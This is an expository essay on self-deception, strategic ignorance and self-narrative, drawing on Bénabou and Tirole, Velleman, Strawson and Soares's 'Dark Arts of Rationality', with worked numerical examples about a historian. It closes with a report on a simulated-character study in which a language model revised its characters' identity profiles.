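Suppose that q is only 0.2, because the colleague finds a weakness in most outlines. If the historian hides every letter, r is 0.2 and her later self will not apply. She can hide at most 65 per cent of the letters and still be believed, because r is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.65) = 0.278.

She would do best to hide exactly 65 per cent of the letters, but she decides about each one after it has arrived. If her later self would apply on finding no letter, hiding each letter gains her 1.5. If hiding has no drawback of its own, she therefore has a reason to hide them all. Her later self knows this, so she never applies when she finds no letter, even if the colleague found nothing wrong, in which case both selves would want her to apply.

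This complete breakdown does not occur if hiding a letter takes enough effort. Suppose hiding one lowers the historian's payoff by 0.3, and she weights this loss like the later payoffs because most of the trouble of avoiding her colleague will come next month. She would hide every letter if her later self always applied on finding none, and would hide no letters if her later self never applied. In equilibrium she hides 65 per cent of them, which leaves her later self indifferent between applying and not, and her later self applies 20 per cent of the time when she finds no letter. Hiding a letter then gains the historian 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, which equals the loss. In Bénabou and Tirole's own set-up the loss would come immediately, so she would weight it more heavily than later gains, and her later self would have to apply a third of the time to offset it.

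The table gives the average value of each arrangement by the earlier self's standards, before she multiplies everything by β.

| Arrangement when q = 0.2 | Letters hidden | How often the later self applies when she finds no letter | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| She binds herself to keep every letter | None | Always | 0.90 |
| She binds herself to a fixed rate, at no cost | 65% | Always | 1.68 |
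| Hiding is free and she cannot bind herself | 65% or more | Never | 0 |
| Hiding costs 0.3 and she cannot bind herself | 65% | 20% | 0.18 |

She is therefore worse off than if she could not hide letters at all. She would give up to 0.9 for an arrangement that made hiding impossible, such as asking the colleague to send a copy of any letter to her assistant. Bénabou and Tirole call this harm self-doubt and compare it to the position of a ruler who cannot be sure of good news because his courtiers dare not bring him bad news.

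Hiding a letter would also do harm if the weakness reduced her chance of winning to 0.3. Applying would then be worth 3 against a cost of 3.5, even to the earlier self, so she would have no reason to encourage it. Her later self would also need a higher r to apply, at least 0.567. If the historian hid every letter out of habit and q was 0.6, her later self would apply each time, and she would lose 0.5 whenever there had been a letter. If q was 0.5, her later self would stop applying, and she would lose the 4.5 she could have had from each sound outline.

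### How much the later self has to understand

These results assume that the later self makes full allowance for hidden letters. Bénabou and Tirole also consider someone who counts only a fraction k of the bad news that she hides. The credibility she gives to a memory without bad news is then

q / (q + k(1 − q)d)

where d is the rate of hiding. With k at 1 this is the ordinary formula, and with k at 0 she takes every memory at face value. If q is 0.2 and the historian hides every letter, her later self will apply as long as k is no more than 0.65. For instance, if k is 0.5, she gives the missing letter a credibility of 0.33 and applies. The average value to the earlier self is then 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.1, more than any arrangement in the table.

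So a little naivety can make a deception work when it would fail under full understanding. Bénabou and Tirole still keep full understanding as their main assumption, because a person with no such understanding could delude herself easily and would never doubt good news. They report that their main results hold for any k above a critical level.

Even when people fully allow for their own forgetting, more of them can overrate themselves than underrate themselves. In an example from Bénabou and Tirole, two-thirds of a population receive news that they have low ability, and three-quarters of them manage to forget it. Five-sixths of the population then remember no bad news. Each of them should have a credence of (1/3) / (5/6) = 0.4 in being one of the able third, which is above the population average of 1/3, so each thinks herself better than average. Half the population overrates itself by 0.4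 and the able third underrates itself by 0.6, so the errors cancel out, as Bayes' rule requires.

### Why there can be several equilibria

When the task took a fixed, known amount of effort, making the later self more confident did the historian no harm as long as the chance of winning was 0.5. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the effort required varies, and the earlier self does not know how much it will be. Greater confidence is then risky, because the later self may persist with a task so hard that even the earlier self would want her to give up.

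Suppose the historian's β is now 0.8 and q is 0.5. The application will take an effort of 4.5 or 6, with equal probability, and she will learn which only when she starts. As before, the fellowship is worth 10, and her chance of winning it is 0.8 after good news and 0.5 after bad news. After bad news, the earlier self wants her to apply if the effort is 4.5, for an expected gain of 0.5, but not if it is 6, for an expected loss of 1.

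If the historian usually keeps her letters, her later self trusts a file without one. Her later self then values the fellowship at 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 and applies whatever the effort. Hiding a letter would bring the historian 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25 on average, so she keeps it. If she usually hides her letters, her later self is more doubtful and values the fellowship at 0.8 × 6.5 = 5.2. Her later self then applies when the effort is 4.5 but not when it is 6. Hiding a letter now brings the historian 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average, so she hides it.

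Each habit therefore sustains itself. Misleading her later self is dangerous only if that self is trusting, and honesty makes it trusting while hiding makes it doubtful. In a third equilibrium, the historian hides a fifth of the letters, and her later self applies half the time when she finds no letter and the effort is 6. Honesty is worth 1.38 to the earlier self, the mixed pattern 1.13 and hiding everything 1.00. But a person used to hiding letters cannot become honest by keeping one, because her later self will not know that the habit has changed. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that a friend or therapist could help by showing her that a better pattern is possible.

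When hiding bad news takes no effort, they find three such equilibria only for an intermediate range of present bias. If the bias is weak enough, overconfidence is the greater danger, so the only equilibrium is to remember everything. If it is strong enough, the need for motivation is greater, so the only equilibrium is to forget all bad news. Because the equilibrium has to jump somewhere between these extremes, two people with almost the same willpower can differ greatly in how honest they are with themselves.

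### When positive thinking defeats itself

Self-deception can also be unavoidable when no honest equilibrium exists. The table shows what happens in the same example if the easier application becomes more likely.

| Chance that the effort is only 4.5 | Average value of keeping every letter | Average value of hiding every letter | What she can sustain without binding herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.38 | 1.00 | Honesty, hiding everything or a mixture |
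| 75% | 1.56 | 1.50 | Only hiding everything |
| 90% | 1.68 | 1.80 | Only hiding everything |

At 75 per cent, it would be worth misleading a trusting later self, because the gain of 0.5 is three times as likely as the loss of 1. The historian would therefore abandon honesty as soon as a letter came. But she would have done better on average if she had bound herself to keep the letters, because a later self who doubts her also refuses the harder application when the outline is sound. She does not consider those good cases when she has a bad letter in her hand.

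At 90 per cent, hiding is better on average because the harder application is too rare for distrust to matter much. Bénabou and Tirole prove a general version of this. If hiding is free and effort costs are spread evenly over a wide enough range, hiding all bad news is always worse than remembering it. For hiding to be better, it is enough that higher costs become rare quickly. The density of costs must fall by more than

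(2 − β) / (1 − β)

per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the cost. With β at 0.6 the figure is 3.5, and with β at 0.9 it is 11. People with weaker willpower are therefore more likely to benefit from positive thinking, which is convenient, since they are also the ones with most reason to practise it.

Psychologists disagree about whether positive illusions are good for people, and Bénabou and Tirole think their model helps explain why. A study of people with weak willpower could find a benefit where one of people with stronger willpower found harm. The model does not show how common each situation is, because that depends on how demanding people's tasks are and how much they allow for their own habit of self-deception.

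The same motive can make a person hide good news. Suppose the historian's application has a 0.6 chance of success if its outline is strong and a 0.3 chance if it is weak, and a final revision that takes 2.5 in effort would raise either chance to 0.9. Revising is then worth 3 if the outline is strong and 6 if it is weak, so her earlier self wants it done in both cases. With β at 0.6, her later self values these gains at 1.8 and 3.6, and will revise only if she thinks the outline is weak. Her earlier self therefore has a reason to forget her colleague's praise.

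Psychologists call this defensive pessimism. Bénabou and Tirole expect it mainly where the reward is pass or fail, as in an exam, because a talented person can then pass with less work. They propose comparing such tasks with others in which talent makes effort more productive. If people hide news to motivate themselves, they should understate their ability to themselves in pass-or-fail tasks and overstate it in the others, whereas people who only want to feel good should prefer flattering news in both.

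### Choosing not to find out

The historian could avoid the problem of hidden letters by never asking her colleague for his opinion. If q is 0.5 and she doesn't ask, her chance of winning is 0.65. Her later self values the fellowship at 3.9 and applies, and the average value is 3. That is the same as asking and hiding every letter, because in both cases her later self learns nothing. If q is 0.2, her later self would not apply without an opinion, so not asking is worth 0. Asking and keeping every letter is worth 0.9, so she should ask if she can bind herself to keep them all.

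Choosing ignorance beforehand differs from forgetting afterwards in what the historian considers. When she decides whether to ask, she considers both good and bad outcomes, so she stays ignorant only if that is better on average. Once a bad letter has come, she considers only that letter, so she can fall into a habit of hiding bad letters and end up worse off.

In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) study someone with changing preferences who consumes a good that affects her later welfare. She does not know how large the effect is, but can gather evidence about it without effort or expense. The paper shows that her successive selves may stop gathering evidence before they know the answer, and that in every equilibrium where they stop early, all of them are better off than in the equilibrium where they learn everything.

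A smoker with a β of 0.6 gets a pleasure of 3 from a cigarette now and expects an average harm of 6 later. At the moment of temptation the harm counts as 3.6, so she abstains. A free health report is equally likely to put the harm at 8 or at 4. If she learns it is 4, she will weigh it as 2.4 and smoke, although beforehand she would not have accepted a harm of 4 for a pleasure of 3. She is better off not opening the report. If the lower figure were 2 instead of 4, and the average were still high enough to stop her, she could learn from the report that the cigarette was worth having, so she would have a reason to open it.

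The result depends on her preferences changing over time and on her being unable to commit to a choice in advance. If β were 1, she would smoke only when her earlier self wanted her to, and free information could never hurt her.

People may also sacrifice something to stay ignorant. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments in which people with fragile self-confidence chose to take a performance-impairing drug before an intelligence test, so that they could learn little about their ability from a bad result. In the fellowship example, when q is 0.5, ignorance is worth 0.75 more than an honest record, or 0.45 after multiplying by β. The historian would accept an immediate loss of up to 0.45 to make her colleague's opinion uninformative, for instance by sending him an outline so hurried that she could learn nothing from his criticism.

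Less confident people can have a stronger motive to do this than more confident ones. If q is 0.9, bad news is so unlikely that ignorance is worth only 0.15 more than an honest record, before multiplying by β. If q is 0.3, ignorance is worth 1.05 more, because the historian is only just confident enough to apply. Below 0.278 she needs good news to get started, so she should look for it. Bénabou and Tirole think this pattern may explain why psychologists have not agreed on whether confident or unconfident people are more defensive.

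Ignorance can help people give in to temptation as well as resist it. The experiment in *Strategic self-ignorance* offered people free information about the calories in restaurant-style meals. It found that 58 per cent of participants chose to ignore the information, and that those at risk consumed significantly more calories as a result. In the paper's model, people dislike guilt, and not knowing about the harm gives them an excuse. A diner who ignores the calorie count to enjoy her meal may look like a smoker who leaves a health report unopened to stay frightened of smoking, but she isn't helping her later self as the smoker is.

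Kopylov and Noor (2009), in *Self-Deception and Choice*, model this second type of deception. Their agent first decides calmly which situations to allow, then picks one of them, and finally decides what to consume in it. She deceives herself at the middle stage, when a desire she will act on later leads her to find respectable reasons for going where she can satisfy it. A recovering alcoholic might find it easy to choose a café over a bar, but harder to choose the café over a restaurant that serves both food and alcohol, because she can tell herself she is going for the food. In one version of the model, she is therefore better off when tempting and harmless options are kept apart. Kopylov and Noor offer this as a rationale for laws that restrict where people can drink or gamble.

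### Hiding news for comfort

A person with no present bias might still want a false belief because it is pleasant. *Selective Memory of a Psychological Agent* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2021) gives both selves the same preferences, which include how the agent feels about her beliefs. The earlier self knows the truth and decides whether to memorise it. The later self forgets whatever the earlier self did not memorise, but understands that a missing memory may mean bad news.

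They find that if memorising always works, then for several broad types of preference there is an equilibrium in which the agent remembers everything. Her later self can assume the worst when a memory is missing, so her earlier self gains nothing by leaving one out. This requires her to be able to record good news as well as bad, but in Bénabou and Tirole's model good news leaves nothing to record. If the historian's colleague also wrote when he found no weakness, she could keep his letters of praise, and her later self could treat a missing letter as criticism. With q at 0.2, the value of the arrangement would rise from 0 to 0.9, even though she could still hide letters.

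This equilibrium breaks down if records can also be lost by accident, because the later self can no longer be sure that a missing record means bad news. Suppose q is 0.5, the historian hides every critical letter, and half the letters of praise get lost in the post. A missing letter then has a credibility of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 0.33, which is enough for her later self to apply when β is 0.6 and the disutility of effort is 3.5. If only one in five letters of praise got lost, the credibility would be 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17, and she would not apply.

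Hagenbach and Koessler show that where news can vary continuously from bad to good, even a small chance that memory will fail rules out complete honesty, provided that beliefs matter enough to how the agent feels. There is always some news she can hide from her future self that would make her noticeably more comfortable, while the loss from acting on the wrong belief would be much smaller. In one group of cases, she chooses between two actions and is happier the better she thinks her situation is. If acting on a false belief would do little damage, she memorises only news that is good enough. Otherwise, she memorises very good and very bad news and forgets what lies between. A job applicant might remember being clearly unqualified for one post and ideal for another, but forget that she was a mediocre candidate for a third.

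Experience may never correct such a person. *Will You Never Learn?* (Gottlieb, 2010) models an agent who receives a long series of good and bad signals about her skill, values a good opinion of herself, and may have to act on that opinion at any time. She remembers how she interpreted each signal but not the signal itself. Early on, she interprets bad signals honestly because they could change what she should do. Later bad signals are less likely to. Suppose she starts by thinking every level of skill equally likely. After eight good signals and two bad ones, her estimate of her chance of success is 9/12, or 0.75, and one more bad signal would lower it to 9/13, or about 0.69. If she should act whenever her estimate is above 0.5, a single bad signal is very unlikely to change her decision, so she has little reason to accept it.

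Gottlieb finds that such an agent eventually explains away all bad news and never learns how skilled she is. First impressions therefore have a lasting effect and can trap her in a low opinion of herself. Once she records every bad signal as a good one, a record of success is no longer evidence of skill, so real successes cannot restore her confidence. This result depends on her caring about her self-image and on each new signal making little difference to her decisions.

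Gottlieb's later model, in *Imperfect memory and choice under risk* (2014), gives a more reassuring result about choices. People in this model also care about their own skill or knowledge and can manipulate their memories, but after they have faced a choice enough times, they behave as expected utility theory predicts. That theory describes how people weigh risks given their beliefs, so someone could satisfy it and still be wrong about her own ability.

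### Beliefs that nobody doubts

The model in *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) has no sceptical later self. The agent enjoys looking forward to good things, so optimism makes her happier before the outcome is known, but it also leads her to make worse decisions. Her beliefs are those that maximise her average happiness over her lifetime, counting both anticipation and results. She does not choose them consciously and does not know that they are biased.

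Some optimism is nearly always best in this model. Suppose that overestimating her chances by x gives the historian 2x in pleasant anticipation and loses her 10x² through worse decisions. An error of 0.01 brings her 0.02 and loses her only 0.001. The best error is 0.1, which brings 0.2 and loses 0.1, and beyond 0.2 she would be better off with accurate beliefs. The loss grows slowly at first because a decision close to the best one is almost as good. Brunnermeier and Parker therefore expect people to be more accurate when mistakes would harm them more, and they mention weather forecasters as people who predict very accurately.

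The beliefs that make her happy earlier may still leave her later selves worse off. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, people overestimate their future income and spend too much when young, so they have less to spend later than they would have had with accurate beliefs. The model counts this loss but sets it against the years of pleasant expectation.

The agent also avoids the self-doubt that makes positive thinking fail in Bénabou and Tirole's model, because she suspects nothing and so doesn't discount good news. This depends on her never discovering how her beliefs arose. If the historian learned that she always overestimated her chances by 0.1, she could subtract it. She would then lose the pleasure of the false belief, but she would also stop making the bad decisions that came with it.

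## Committing to a story about oneself

So far the historian has tried to influence her later selves by hiding news from them. She could also write down what sort of person she is, for them to use as a guide. The sentence "I keep going after setbacks" is a self-narrative, a description of herself that she also uses to decide what to do. It may be false when she writes it, but her later selves might make it true by acting on it.

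### The self as narrator

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that the self is a useful fiction. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (1992), he compares it to an object's centre of gravity, which helps us predict when the object will tip over even though it is not a physical part of the object. He thinks the self is the main character in the stories people tell about themselves. He imagines a machine that writes a novel beginning "Call me Gilbert". If engineers put the machine on wheels, the novel might start to match what happens to the machine, so that if someone hits it with a bat, Gilbert soon gets hit in the story. Dennett still considers Gilbert a fictional character, and he thinks human selves are fictional in much the same way.

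J. David Velleman, replying in *The Self as Narrator* (2005), agrees that people invent themselves but argues that they really are the characters they invent. A narrator who also controls a body can keep her story accurate by describing what she is already doing, or by saying what she will do and then doing it. If the historian thinks "I'm going to the archive now" and goes partly because she thought so, her story is both invented and true.

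Velleman explains this by people's desire to understand their own behaviour. They prefer to do what makes sense to them, and an action makes more sense if it fits what they have already told themselves. This preference can decide between actions that a person already has reasons to take. Suppose that on a wet Monday, going to the archive is worth 5 to the historian and staying at home is worth 5.5. If she has told herself that she is going, staying at home would feel out of character and be worth 1 less, so she goes. If staying at home were worth 8, she would stay anyway, and her story would be false. She can therefore choose among several stories that she would act out if she told them to herself, but telling herself a story doesn't always make it true.

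In an earlier paper, *Epistemic Freedom* (1989), Velleman argued that this gives people unusual freedom in what they believe about their next actions. Before she decides, the historian could believe that she will go or that she will stay, and she would be right either way. Her evidence does not require either belief, so she deceives nobody by choosing one. Dennett's comparison with a centre of gravity explains why a story about oneself can be useful, but does not provide this test of whether someone can adopt the story honestly.

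A trip to the archive takes an hour, so the self who announces it is almost the same as the self who goes. The book takes two years, and in that time the historian's later selves may forget the story, stop believing it or want something else.

### People who do not live by a story

In *Against Narrativity* (2004), the philosopher Galen Strawson rejects both the claim that people normally experience their lives as narratives and the claim that they ought to. He distinguishes Diachronic people, who feel that the self they are now was there in the past and will be there in the future, from Episodic people, who have little or no such feeling. Strawson considers himself Episodic. He knows that he is the same human being as the child in his memories, but does not feel that his present self was there.

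Strawson thinks Episodic people can live good lives, and that telling one's own story can do harm. Each retelling may change the memory, so people who often tell their own story risk understanding themselves less accurately. In Sawa and colleagues' experiments, the people who tried to repeat their old guesses showed a mild version of this problem, since they tended to remember their choices as more sensible than they were.

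A defender of Velleman could reply that even an Episodic person has to know what she is doing when she makes coffee, and that this is a small narrative. Strawson anticipates this, and says that if making coffee counts, the claim that everyone lives by a narrative is trivial. His own experience is good evidence against the claim about whole lives, although it can't show how many people are like him. But Velleman's mechanism doesn't require a life story. An Episodic historian could follow the rule "after a harsh review, open the next box within a week" without seeing it as part of a longer story.

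But she might have less loyalty to whoever wrote the rule. If she feels no closer to her self of two years ago than to a colleague, "I have always been this sort of person" will not persuade her much. A note that explains why opening the box helps is more likely to.

### When believing makes it true

Yudkowsky thought a self-fulfilling belief could be honest, provided the person has enough potential for it to come true once she holds it. He mentioned persistence in adversity as another example in a reply to commenters on *Don't Believe You'll Self-Deceive*.

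Let c be the historian's credence that she will return to work within a week of a setback, and let f(c) be the real chance that she will, given that credence. As before, she can honestly hold a credence only if it matches the real chance:

f(c) = c

More than one credence may meet this condition. Suppose that if c is below 0.5, she avoids her folders and has a 0.2 chance of returning within the week. If c is 0.5 or more, she opens them and has a 0.85 chance. Credences of 0.2 and 0.85 would each be accurate if she held them, so she cannot choose between them on the evidence alone. She has good reason to choose 0.85, and she can do so without deceiving herself.

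Now suppose her chances are 0.1 if she is pessimistic and 0.4 if she is hopeful. Being hopeful requires a credence of at least 0.5, but the real chance would then be only 0.4, so her only honest credence is 0.1. Being hopeful would still make her four times as likely to return, even though her credence would be mistaken. Yudkowsky describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. She could solve it by improving her chances first, for example by asking her assistant to put the next box on her desk after a bad review. If that raised the 0.4 to 0.6, she could honestly hold a credence of 0.6.

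The historian has to estimate f from her own record, which is difficult. If she usually recovered from setbacks when she felt hopeful, the hope may have helped her, or those setbacks may have been smaller, which made her more hopeful and also made recovery easier. Her good and bad Mondays raised the same problem.

The wording of the story matters too, because if "I have always kept going after setbacks" is false, nothing she does later will make it true. She could instead say "From now on, I open the next box within a week", which makes no claim about her past. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post recommended saying "I have the potential to be" someone who keeps going in the face of adversity, which is more likely to be true than saying that one already is. The commenter warned that people who tell themselves they already have a difficult quality may not practise it, and may then blame themselves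 when they turn out to lack it.

The historian can also commit to something without predicting that she will do it. In an example from Michael Bratman, a cyclist intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but doubts that he will, because he tends to ride home on autopilot. She could resolve to open the next box while giving herself only a 0.4 chance of doing it. Her doubt would be a good reason to set a reminder.

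The sentence "my willpower never runs out" fails the test. It is adapted from one in *Dark Arts of Rationality* (Soares, 2014) that Soares said helped him study for longer, although he believed it was false. Suppose that believing it lets the historian work for five hours instead of four. Then "I can work for five hours" is true if she believes it, but "my willpower never runs out" is false however firmly she believes it, because she will eventually have to stop.

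Psychologists disagree about whether self-control runs down with use in the way Soares assumed. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger et al., 2016) repeated a standard test in 23 laboratories and found an average effect close to zero. The tasks were short, though, so the result does not suggest that anyone can work without limit.

The false belief may have helped Soares because it contained a true one. He used the sentence to keep from treating early tiredness as a reason to quit, and said he still stopped when he was really worn out. If the historian could do another useful hour on seven of the ten afternoons when she first feels finished, she could tell herself exactly that. Soares reported that the exaggerated version motivated him much more than the milder "my willpower is not depleted yet", though he thought this might reflect his own personality.

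### The likeness to Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky noticed an apparent similarity between self-fulfilling beliefs and Löb's theorem, but had not decided whether it was real. Under the theorem, a formal system that proves "if A has a proof, then A" also proves A. If we replace "has a proof" with "is something I believe", the theorem seems to imply that anyone who accepts "if I believe I will keep going, I will" must believe that she will keep going.

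This does not hold for people. The historian can accept without contradiction that she will keep going if she believes she will keep going, and that she will stop if she believes she will stop, because accepting both leaves her free to hold either belief. No consistent formal system can prove the corresponding pair of statements, because by Löb's theorem it would then prove both that she keeps going and that she stops. The historian's belief also causes her to keep going, whereas a proof does not cause what it proves.

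The likeness is much closer for a program that decides by searching for proofs. Suppose a program continues its task if it finds a proof that it will continue, and has unlimited time to search. From its design, one can prove that if such a proof exists, the program continues. By Löb's theorem, the proof does exist, so the program finds it and continues. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) used similar reasoning to show that two programs will cooperate if each does so whenever it can prove that the other will. By contrast, a person who wants to rely on a self-fulfilling belief has to find evidence that it works and then still adopt it.

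### Inferring who one is from what one did

It takes no effort to write a sentence in a notebook, so a later self may not believe it. Suppose a historian has a credence of 0.5 that she is devoted to scholarship. She would write "I am devoted to this book" 90 per cent of the time if she were devoted and 70 per cent if she were not. When she later reads the sentence, her credence should rise only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 0.56. If she instead finds that she worked through a public holiday, which she would do 60 per cent of the time if devoted and 15 per cent if not, it should rise to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.15) = 0.8.

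Bénabou and Tirole built a theory of identity on this kind of inference in *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011). Their earlier model was about how people judge their willpower. In this one, people judge their deeper values from their past choices. A good opinion of one's values can be pleasant and can help with self-control, so people treat it as an asset. They invest in it by doing things they can later take as evidence of who they are.

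These investments can leave people worse off. Suppose working through the holiday makes the historian worse off by 1.5 if she is devoted and by 3 if she is not. Her later self expects only a devoted historian to do it, and gets a pleasure from her self-image equal to 2 times her credence that she is devoted. Working therefore adds 2 to her later pleasure, which is enough to make a devoted historian work but not one who isn't devoted. The devoted historian ends up with 0.5 and the other with 0, an average of 0.25. If the archive had been closed that day, both would have kept a credence of 0.5 and had a pleasure of 1, so even the devoted historian would have been better off.

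Caring more about an identity can make the problem worse. If the historian's self-image were worth 1 times her credence, neither kind of historian would work through the holiday, and each would end up with 0.5. When it is worth twice as much, she can end up with an average of 0.25. Bénabou and Tirole describe a similar treadmill, on which people who have already invested heavily in an identity keep investing more. However, the example leaves out self-control. If knowing that she was devoted helped the historian finish her book, losing the holiday could be worthwhile.

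Unlike the students who kept an arm in cold water on purpose, the historian gives herself real evidence of her devotion by working through the holiday, because only a devoted historian finds the sacrifice worthwhile. Her later self can learn from it even if she remembers doing it partly to impress herself.

Bénabou and Tirole use the same idea to explain why people avoid even thinking about some choices. Suppose a television company offers to buy a sensational version of the historian's findings. A devoted historian would ask about the fee 20 per cent of the time, and a less devoted one 80 per cent of the time. If she asks, her credence that she is devoted should fall from 0.5 to 0.2, even if she turns the money down. She may therefore prefer not to ask, which protects the story she tells about herself but prevents her from finding out what she would have done.

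### A shared identity in place of calculation

An agent who knows what sort of person she is may not need to predict what each of her later selves will do. The forum post about Charlie and Dean, who stay up too late, suggests that a shared identity could work like a Schelling fence, a line so clear that people expect one another to respect it without having agreed to. A self who accepts the identity follows it and assumes that her other selves will too.

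Committing to a story about oneself could save much calculation. An agent with three options on each of ten days has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences to compare, and what is best today may depend on what each later self expects the next one to do. If she adopts the identity "I choose the second option every day", she only has to check whether today's choice fits. The simplest identity the post considers is an intention to repeat a fixed sequence, much as people organise their lives around routines.

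The post conjectures that some agents whose selves each do their best given their beliefs can be described as following a shared identity, and that the selves can rely on this identity instead of calculating. It gives no proof. It also does not yet state the conjecture exactly, because its model covers what one self believes later selves will do, but not what it thinks they will believe. The post does not fully explain which threats an identity makes credible.

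A further difficulty is that almost any pattern of behaviour can be described as following some identity. The agent who settled for half of what she could have had, because she feared her later selves, could be said to have an identity based on distrust. That identity would spare her the calculation but leave her in the same bad pattern. A useful theorem would have to specify which identities lead to good patterns, and perhaps which ones are simple enough for later selves to recognise. If people have to infer their identities from their past choices, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model, they would also still have to do some of the calculation.

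### Soares's false deadline

Soares's post describes how he chose to tell himself stories he knew to be false. He used some of them only on particular occasions. For instance, he thought it moderately likely that he could eventually understand any idea another person had understood, but he treated this as certain when he was studying something far beyond him. He wrote that he never fully believed it at other times, but could act as though he did, and that this was enough to keep him going.

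In a reply to *Dark Arts of Rationality*, Soares explained how to build such a belief. A person collects any evidence for it, however weak, and ignores all evidence against it. She counts each success in its favour, and when she fails, she reminds herself that the belief was never meant to be accurate. In the credibility formula, d is 1 because she hides all the bad news, so her growing confidence is no evidence of her ability. This may do little harm if she uses the belief only to keep studying and relies on her ordinary judgement to decide what to study. Soares advised readers to check these confined beliefs regularly against what they really thought.

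Another of Soares's beliefs had no such boundaries. He had decided to work on the danger from advanced AI that does not share human aims. His considered view was that the danger was probably decades away and that other outcomes were possible, but he had convinced himself at a gut level that there was a fixed deadline of fifteen years. He said the feeling was always present and made him go faster unless he deliberately slowed down.

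Soares's reason was that people achieve more when they specialise. If a problem deserves 30 per cent of the world's research effort, he argued, it is better for 30 per cent of researchers to work on it full time than for every researcher to give it 30 per cent of their time. But someone who works on it full time has to ignore other problems that seem nearly as serious, and Soares's intuitions kept drawing him towards them. The deadline made his chosen problem feel urgent enough to hold his attention.

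He did not recommend this technique to others and warned that it could cause guilt and intense stress, but he was confident that he could back out and correct his intuitions if he needed to. He was predicting what a later self would do after he had deliberately distorted that self's judgement. That self would have to notice that something was wrong before backing out, and someone who feels that time is running out is less likely to stop and check.

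The historian would face the same risk if she convinced herself that a rival was about to publish. Suppose this false deadline makes her 20 per cent more productive. Suppose also that there is a chance p that new evidence will favour a different plan for the book. Switching to that plan would make her work worth 50 per cent more, but in her hurry she would miss the evidence. Her work is worth 1 + 0.5p on average without the false deadline and 1.2 with it, so the deadline is worthwhile only if p is below 0.4, even before she counts the stress. She would have to estimate p before she adopted the deadline, because afterwards she might not be able to judge it fairly.

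Soares has since disclaimed the post in a note at the top. He says that his past self lacked the skill to keep what was good in the techniques and discard what was bad, and that people can have all the benefits without making their beliefs less accurate. According to a commenter who checked the Internet Archive, he added the note between 12 April and 16 June 2023, about nine years after he wrote the post. By then he had seen much more of how the techniques worked out, so his later verdict probably deserves more weight than his earlier confidence. But he does not say in the note whether he got rid of the deadline or whether it had harmed him. One commenter asked whether he had ever backed out and what it was like, and got no answer.

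### The replies to Soares

Several readers had similar experiences. One keeps a bedroom clock fifteen minutes fast and says it gets them out of bed sooner, although they know it is wrong. Another reported a year of excellent progress, mostly thanks to "megalomaniac beliefs". This reader had slowed down after realising the beliefs were inaccurate, and planned to bring them back when needed. A third suggested wearing an amulet or a similar reminder while using a false belief, to keep the belief's boundaries clear.

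Other readers thought that some of the beliefs were not false. Soares had suggested telling oneself that drinking water makes one feel better, since a placebo can work even on people who know it is a placebo. One reply pointed out that if the belief does make the person feel better, it is true because she holds it. Such a belief meets the condition for an honest story.

The most detailed objection came from a commenter who practises hypnosis. He argued that false beliefs help only by directing people's attention, which people can do without them. His wrestling coach used to say that anyone who could not believe he would win would lose. The commenter accepted that he might lose, concentrated on winning, and said he won a few matches nobody expected him to win. He thought this attitude was more stable because a setback could not disprove it. He also described a friend who used self-hypnosis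 to numb a sprained ankle, kept running on it and regretted it. He admitted that he had once run on a sprained foot without numbing it, but said he would have stopped if it had hurt more.

Soares replied that he was quite confident some states of mind could be reached only through self-deception. Nobody in the discussion could settle this. The commenter's success shows that he could wrestle well without false beliefs, but it is weak evidence about what Soares needed in order to study.

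The strongest warning came from a reader who had tried to adopt the kind of gut-level belief Soares described. This reader found it hard to respond to new evidence and to talk to others about the risks of AI. In a later edit, they wrote that the effects had been significantly worse than first reported and included "a ton of burnout and emotional trauma".

These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment, so they can't show how often such techniques help or harm. They do suggest that it matters whether a belief is confined. The owner of the fast clock can look at another clock at any time, but the burned-out reader's belief was always active and affected how they saw new evidence. Soares drew a similar line in the original post, defending confined beliefs as sensible but calling unconfined ones unhealthy.

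### Simulated agents that rewrote their identities

Researchers have also studied self-descriptions in language models, where they can record every revision. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) placed 25 simulated characters, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a desert world where they needed water to survive. Each character had a fixed profile of its values, personality, goals and moral boundaries, and a copy of that profile that it could edit. The characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless.

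The characters also stored memories and scored each one for importance. When the total importance of new memories reached a threshold, the program gave the model both profiles and some of the most important memories, and the model decided whether to revise the editable profile. The program also saved the current profile at fixed intervals, so the researchers could see it at times other than when a character chose to change.

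In nine pilot runs, the characters added 111 moral boundaries. The most common theme was self-deception, which accounted for 27 of them (24 per cent). One character wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Another, Hale, revised its profile five times in one run without completing a trade, and eventually described itself as capable of self-deception.

A separate study varied the threshold for reflection, with one short run at each of three settings. Of the 25 characters in each run, 5 revised their profiles at a threshold of 40, 2 at 80 and 1 at 150. The first revisions also came later at higher thresholds, at an average of 18.6, 27 and 35 time steps respectively. Both results are largely to be expected, because a higher threshold gives characters fewer chances to reflect. Only 8 of the 75 characters revised their profiles, too few to show whether the threshold affects what they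 write.

Ng and colleagues caution that the statements about self-deception are not evidence of self-knowledge or of a lasting change in values. The instructions did not mention self-deception, but they asked the model to compare two descriptions of a character and decide whether it had changed, which may have encouraged it to write about moral growth. The desert setting or the model's training to be helpful and harmless could have had the same effect. The researchers have not yet run the comparison without assigned personalities, which would help separate these explanations. They also identified the theme of self-deception only after looking at the results, and nobody has independently repeated the classification.

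Counting new boundaries can also mislead. In one run, the ruthless characters ended with nine more boundaries than they started with. After the researchers removed close paraphrases and sorted the rest, they found only one more boundary that protected other people. Characters that died early had no chance to revise anything, so the longest stories of self-discovery came only from survivors.

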